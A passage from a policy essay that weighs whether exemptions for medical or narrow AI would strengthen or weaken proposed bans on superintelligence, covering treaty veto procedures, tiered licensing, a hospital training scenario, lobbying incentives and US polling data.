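The remaining options are much worse. If the United States let the hospital group train anyway, the draft treaty would presume that the run aimed at superintelligence. China could then claim a right to take "Protective Actions", a last resort that can include cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centre. The United States could instead leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. A government would almost certainly do neither for one medical model, so the hospital group would have to give up.

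The Director-General could do little to protect the hospital. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term, renewable once, so one who wanted a second term would have good reason not to annoy either government.

Requiring several approvals reduces the risk of permitting a dangerous model. Suppose the Director-General and the two governments each reject 10% of safe models and accept 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

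| Approvals needed | Safe models wrongly blocked | Dangerous models wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 10.4% |

If a single dangerous model could be catastrophic, the stricter procedure is worth the lost medical tools. But the calculation overstates the procedure's benefits, because all three reviewers would probably rely on the same test results and make some of the same mistakes. A government that vetoes models to gain leverage would also block far more than 10% of safe ones.

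A deadline for each decision and a duty to give a safety reason would help without removing either government's veto. The alternative draft on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes further, requiring ten votes out of 15 so that no single country could block an exception. The United States and China might not accept that. An independent panel could review disputed cases, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that governments might resist being bound by one because they might weigh the risks differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and see the experts' power as a limit on their sovereignty. Finke is discussing experts who decide when to relax a whole agreement, but the objection also applies to a single exception. Governments would more easily accept a panel that published its advice and left the decision to them, and its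 advice would at least make a purely political veto embarrassing.

### Tiers between the two extremes

Aguirre proposes basing the level of review on how many of three properties he considers dangerous (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has in a strong form. The table summarises his tiers. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

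| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the properties | No duties | No duties |
| 1 | One property | No duties | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Two properties | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, a permanent off switch and other safeguards |
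| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The lowest tier is a categorical exemption, and the third resembles a licence. The tiers let officials focus on the systems most likely to cause serious harm. They also group some surprisingly different systems together. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as strong only in generality and AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence, so both belong in tier 1, although a carve-out for narrow AI would cover only AlphaFold. The website for his essay, Keep The Future Human, also lists an auction-bidding bot, a small language model and AlphaGo among the least problematic systems.

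His definition of strong autonomy covers systems that people can "easily" turn into agents, as well as those that already act on their own. This partly solves the problem of a chatbot that needs only scaffolding to become an agent. Read strictly, though, the definition would move most capable chatbots up a tier, since connecting a model to tools is now routine.

The tiers depend on abilities that nobody can measure until the model exists, but the duties in tiers 2 and 3 begin before training. A developer might register a model as tier 2 in good faith and discover afterwards that it belonged in tier 3, which requires advance approval. The authority could use training computation and data to assign a provisional tier and correct it after testing. Aguirre also accepts that some narrow systems need closer scrutiny than their properties suggest. He thinks an expert AI system for virology, for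 example, should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licences as part of *A Narrow Path*, its plan to prevent superintelligence. In its briefing for the United States, developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A version for other countries calls for independent national regulators to license developers whose models exceed thresholds for computation and benchmarks of general intelligence. Adding benchmarks is sensible because a small model can be more general than a large one. Aguirre endorses the plan but describes it as more centralised than his own, with outright rather than graduated prohibitions, and thinks it would take even more political will.

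Licensing gives whoever runs the regulator a lot of power. In a country where the ruling party controls the civil service, a formally independent regulator may not be independent in practice. Even in a democracy, the officials best able to judge an advanced model will often have worked for an AI company or hope to do so. Companies can also influence how an exempt category is drafted, but usually only once, and in view of their competitors and the public. A licensing office would face the same pressure with every application.

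### A hospital group trains a model

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. A thousand H100 chips could do it in about five weeks. The group is considering two designs. One is a scan reader, trained on medical images and test results, which can only mark suspicious areas and choose from a list of diagnoses. The other is a general chatbot, trained on medical records and trillions of words of ordinary text so that it can discuss cases with doctors.

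The treaty is meant to stop the development of more capable general models. By that standard, the group should be free to train the scan reader but not the assistant. Aguirre, who accepts controllable general tools, might reasonably disagree about the assistant.

A categorical exemption for "medical AI" would permit both the scan reader and the assistant, because the group would only have to show a medical purpose, which both designs have. A size limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with no exceptions would make the opposite mistake and block the scan reader along with the assistant. Raising the limit to 10²⁵ would permit both again.

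A category based on training data and outputs would work better. It could exempt any model that learns only from images and measurements and can only choose from a fixed list of answers. That would permit the scan reader and exclude the assistant, but it would also exclude a harmless scan reader that wrote two-sentence reports, because the drafters had not anticipated one. Careful wording can reduce such errors, but the drafters would have to revise the description as new designs appeared.

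Under a licensing system, an official could look at the short-report version and see that it was harmless. But the group would have to submit its code and data, wait for a decision and risk vetoes. If that took nine months, the hospitals could keep using older software, so their patients would lose an improvement, not all access to AI. A small hospital might not apply if it couldn't afford the lawyers.

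An official could also wrongly license the assistant. The group would apply with the support of enthusiastic doctors, good test results on medical questions and patients who might benefit. The official would have to refuse because of abilities the group hadn't mentioned and didn't plan to use. Refusing would be harder if the authority had already licensed a slightly less general assistant for another hospital, and applicants would soon learn to cite earlier cases, as device makers do.

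A hybrid could exempt the scan reader under the data-and-output category and require a licence for anything else above the size limit. The group would declare the scan reader, an inspector would check it once, and training could begin. The short-report version would need only a simple licence. To license the assistant, the group would have to show that no narrower system would do the job. Given the treaty's aim, the application would probably fail, since a scan reader and an existing general model could together do most of the work.

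| Method | Scan reader | Conversational assistant | Most likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category by purpose | Permitted | Wrongly permitted | A medical label covers a general model |
| Size limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Wrongly blocked | Blocked | Large narrow models become illegal |
| Licence | Permitted, unless somebody vetoes it | Probably blocked | Delay, political vetoes and sympathetic officials |
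| Hybrid | Permitted after one inspection | Probably blocked | Changes between tests, and delays at renewal |

Licences under the hybrid could last two years, with new tests every six months and after any important change, such as a connection to new tools. The six-monthly tests could catch changes that the group fails to report. If these changes happen at random times and the tests can detect them, the authority would discover them after three months on average, compared with a year if it tested only at the two-year renewal. More frequent tests would catch changes sooner but cost the hospital and the authority more.

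Expiry dates are easy to check, which Finke counts as one of their main advantages, but people can prepare for them. He warns that AI developers who expected a whole agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. A licence holder would have the opposite incentive, to make the model indispensable before renewal, for example by building it into every department so that officials would be afraid to switch it off.

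The authority could weaken that incentive by deciding in advance what happens when a licence runs out. If officials were late in deciding on renewal, the hospital could keep running the model for up to six months, without further training or new tools. If they refused renewal, the hospital would have the same period to switch to another system. The licence should also forbid the group from publishing the weights.

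## Do carve-outs win support for a ban or weaken it?

A hospital group that expects to keep its AI for reading scans has less reason to lobby against a ban, and campaigners promise exceptions largely for this reason. But companies can use one exception to argue for the next, and some advocates think any exception makes a ban harder to explain and negotiate. Both effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

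### Who might a carve-out win over?

Carve-outs are aimed at people who fear superintelligence but want what AI might do for them, and there seem to be many such people. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those surveyed, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop "expert-level AI", which the questionnaire described as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks. Yet 56% thought that nobody should ever develop such systems, or that nobody should do so until they were confirmed to be safe and controllable. At least 39% must therefore have held both views. A ban that visibly protected medical research would suit them well.

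The Institute appeals to these people by contrasting two kinds of AI. In Hardin's release for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need to reach for" superintelligence to get the most from AI. Casar made a similar but looser appeal when he said his bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs".

Sponsors of a ban will probably need a definite answer for people who fear it would stop medical research. In a November 2026 post on X, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, repeated the call for a ban. A user who said he had stage 4 lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-powered research could save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. One reply doesn't measure public opinion, but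 it is an effective argument against a ban. Ansari could answer it more easily with a written exemption for medical research than with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because few voters would see that the threshold protects medical research.

Some companies might actively support a ban. A firm that sells only mammogram software competes with general chatbots that are getting better at reading scans. A ban on new general models would hold back those competitors, so the firm could gain from supporting the ban and from keeping the exception narrow. Developers who build scientific tools on general models, as Google did with TxGemma, would gain much less, because the ban would stop them from getting better models to build on.

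Other supporters don't need a carve-out. The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, although its sponsors had advertised no exemption for medicine or science. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes that is unlikely to withhold support because a medical exemption is missing.

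### Critics whom an exception would not satisfy

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026) that "more capable AI systems" could accelerate medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families. Because he credits these gains to more capable systems, an exemption for narrow tools would leave much of his objection unanswered. The sponsors could reply that the AI-assisted drugs now in late trials came from specialist software, but Castro could answer that the recent gains in mathematics did not come from such software.

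Castro also argued that the worst risks are speculative and that China would keep developing advanced AI while the United States stopped. An exception for hospitals wouldn't affect either argument. But he was responding to an announcement that didn't mention exceptions, so his statement is poor evidence that a well-drafted exception wouldn't have softened his view.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, is closer to the sponsors' position. According to Roll Call, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said they "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach" and didn't endorse the ban. Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international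 agreement. Linking the pause to talks with China would be more likely to win over these critics than exempting medical AI.

An exemption for narrow AI wouldn't satisfy people who worry that the ban covers today's chatbots. They need a tighter definition of superintelligence or an explicit guarantee that existing models can stay in use.

A list of permitted AI could still help to explain the bill. One reason is that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". If the name catches on, some voters will think a ban on superintelligence is a ban on AI. A sentence stating that mammogram readers and weather models stay legal would then correct that misunderstanding, even if it had no legal effect.

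### How an exception could cost support

Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions even for governments or militaries, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for *Time*. He might have allowed one exception if he had complete freedom to write the law, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. This AI could not be trained on text from the internet or to the point where it started "talking or planning". He would have dropped even this exception if it was "remotely complicating the issue".

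Yudkowsky's conditions are a good description of a model that is likely to stay narrow. Evo 2, which has learned only from DNA, would probably meet them, and TxGemma would not. But he offered the exception because he hoped biological AI could help make people more intelligent, which he thought was more likely to go well than building extremely intelligent machines. He wasn't trying to win over patients or drug companies.

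Yudkowsky's reason for refusing other exceptions was also about support, but from foreign governments. If the moratorium began in the United States, he wrote, China would need to see that the Americans weren't seeking an advantage. An exemption that pleases American drug companies might look to Chinese officials like permission for American AI companies to continue the banned work under another name. Surveys of American voters can't measure that distrust. The model treaty from the institute he founded addresses it by giving both governments a veto, but an exception that either government can veto is less valuable to a hospital.

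Within one country, the more obvious risk is that companies will relabel general models as narrow ones. If supporters saw general models on sale as hospital assistants or research tools, they could reasonably conclude that the ban was for show. Competitors that had obeyed the ban would have a strong reason to demand the same treatment.

An exception also creates groups with an interest in widening it. Suppose Congress exempted AI for diagnosis. Hospitals would soon want the same system to handle billing, and medical schools would want it for teaching. Each request would be small and come from people with a lot to gain, while everyone would share the harm of a slightly weaker ban. American plant nurseries, which kept using methyl bromide under the quarantine label, benefited from a similar imbalance.

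How hard a sector lobbies for a wide exception probably depends on what its companies sell. A firm that sells only mammogram-reading AI has reason to keep the exception narrow. Google makes both AlphaFold and Gemini, so it would have reason to use AlphaFold's popularity to defend an exception wide enough to cover Gemini. If drafters base the exception on training data and outputs, it mostly helps specialists, who might report a rival that stretched it. An exception based on purpose helps any company that can describe a suitable purpose, so it would probably attract more lobbying.

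Naming the exempt sectors also draws attention to those left out. Many more people use chatbots for writing, study and office work than take part in trials of AI-designed drugs. A teacher who reads that hospitals, but not schools, may use new AI could come to oppose the ban. Permission to keep using existing chatbots would matter more to her than any carve-out for science.

### What the surveys have tested

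No published survey appears to have tested whether exceptions raise or lower support for a ban. A pollster could test this by describing a ban to one random group of people and the same ban with an exception to another.

The closest results come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents chose between two policies, and some questions paired the same ban with different alternatives. The ban would have barred AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

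| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI was 42 points lower when the alternative was safety standards. Many people who choose a ban seem to want some kind of control and will accept a milder form if offered one. This is a problem for the coalition argument because standards already let medical AI continue without an exception. The ban would need about 30 more points to win a majority against standards. Even if everyone in the 13% who were unsure backed the ban, it would still have to win about a quarter of the people who chose standards, which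 is a lot to expect from an exception for medicine.

The same survey has a more encouraging result for advocates, with 82% agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This would restrict much less than a ban on everything more powerful than today's AI, which may explain some of the gap between 82% and 21%. But the Institute asked people only whether they agreed with the statement and didn't offer a rival policy. People agree more readily when they don't have to give anything up, and we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from each effect.

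Bryson Gillette asked separately about expert-level and superhuman AI, and people were somewhat more opposed to superhuman AI, which the firm described as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". For superhuman AI, 64% thought nobody should develop it, at least until it was safe, compared with 56% for expert-level AI. The share who wanted it never developed was 30% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

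Americans distinguish between levels of AI, but not very sharply. Both systems described in the questionnaire were general, and the expert-level one could run a company or a research project without human guidance. The questionnaire didn't include a narrow tool, such as software that reads mammograms, so we can't tell from it how many opponents of superintelligence would be happy to see narrow tools continue, though the number is probably large.

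Surveys suggest that AI in science and medicine is less popular than campaigners for a ban might hope. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% thought it would make life worse. It also found that 59.4% agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that adults were divided about AI's impact on health care. An exemption for "science" might therefore worry some of the people a ban is meant to reassure, and an exemption for a familiar use, such as cancer screening, might do better.

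Other surveys fit the idea that people want to limit AI without losing it altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll of 2,051 adults, taken 16 to 18 September 2026, in which most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. Respondents were also optimistic about scientific advances. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* draws on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. If AI being "in charge" is what bothers people, an exception for tools may match public opinion better than one for narrow AI.

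Polls on the ban itself suggest that a ban can be popular without a prominent carve-out, but they don't show whether adding one would raise or lower support. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so voters were reacting to a description of it and not to its text. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on 30 October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

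A survey experiment could cheaply test whether carve-outs win support. If 60% of people supported a plain ban and 65% supported one with a medical exception, a pollster would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A survey the size of the AI Policy Institute's, split into two groups, could reliably detect only a gap of about eight or nine points or more. Some groups should also read a rebuttal, for example that the exception is a loophole or that it doesn't cover ChatGPT, because voters would hear such arguments in a real campaign.

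Even a large experiment would measure only voters' reactions. Companies and hospital associations would decide whether to oppose a ban after their lawyers had read the text. Any erosion of the ban would happen over years, and to study it, researchers would have to compare how real exceptions change after legislators pass them.

### After the November elections

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. The next day, Ansari called for a pause and a ban to be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". The election is weak evidence of what voters think about carve-outs, or even about superintelligence. Roughly 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

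Those worries have brought together people as far apart as Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who both oppose data centres, according to Axios. A scientific exception offers this part of the coalition nothing. A data centre that trains protein models is as noisy as one that trains chatbots, and neighbours who fought to keep it out might resent a law that gave it special treatment.

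The Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in November. That month's accounts of it in The Standard and Tom's Guide don't mention an amendment to add an exception for medicine, science or narrow AI. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill and can add an exception then without an amendment.

The bill's backers would need support well beyond their own wing of the party. Landes doubts that all Democrats would back a bill with 20-year prison sentences. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. A carve-out might matter most to a few Republicans and moderate Democrats who like the bill's aim but fear voting against medical research.

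The kind of exception matters for those votes. The Standard reports that a Trump executive order rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models. Republicans who agree with the order would find it easier to accept an exemption for whole categories of AI than a new department that decides which hospitals may have AI. Drafters seeking a compromise could therefore move towards broad categories, which are easier to exploit than licences.

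Casar's idea of a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement would avoid some of these problems. A ban on AI that builds better versions of itself wouldn't cover AI that reads mammograms, so it wouldn't need to exempt it. No sector would have to apply for an exemption or lobby to keep one. The bill would also be easier to explain than a broad ban with a list of exceptions. But it would leave companies free to train larger general models by ordinary methods, and they would have strong reason to lobby for a definition of self-improvement that excluded their own research.
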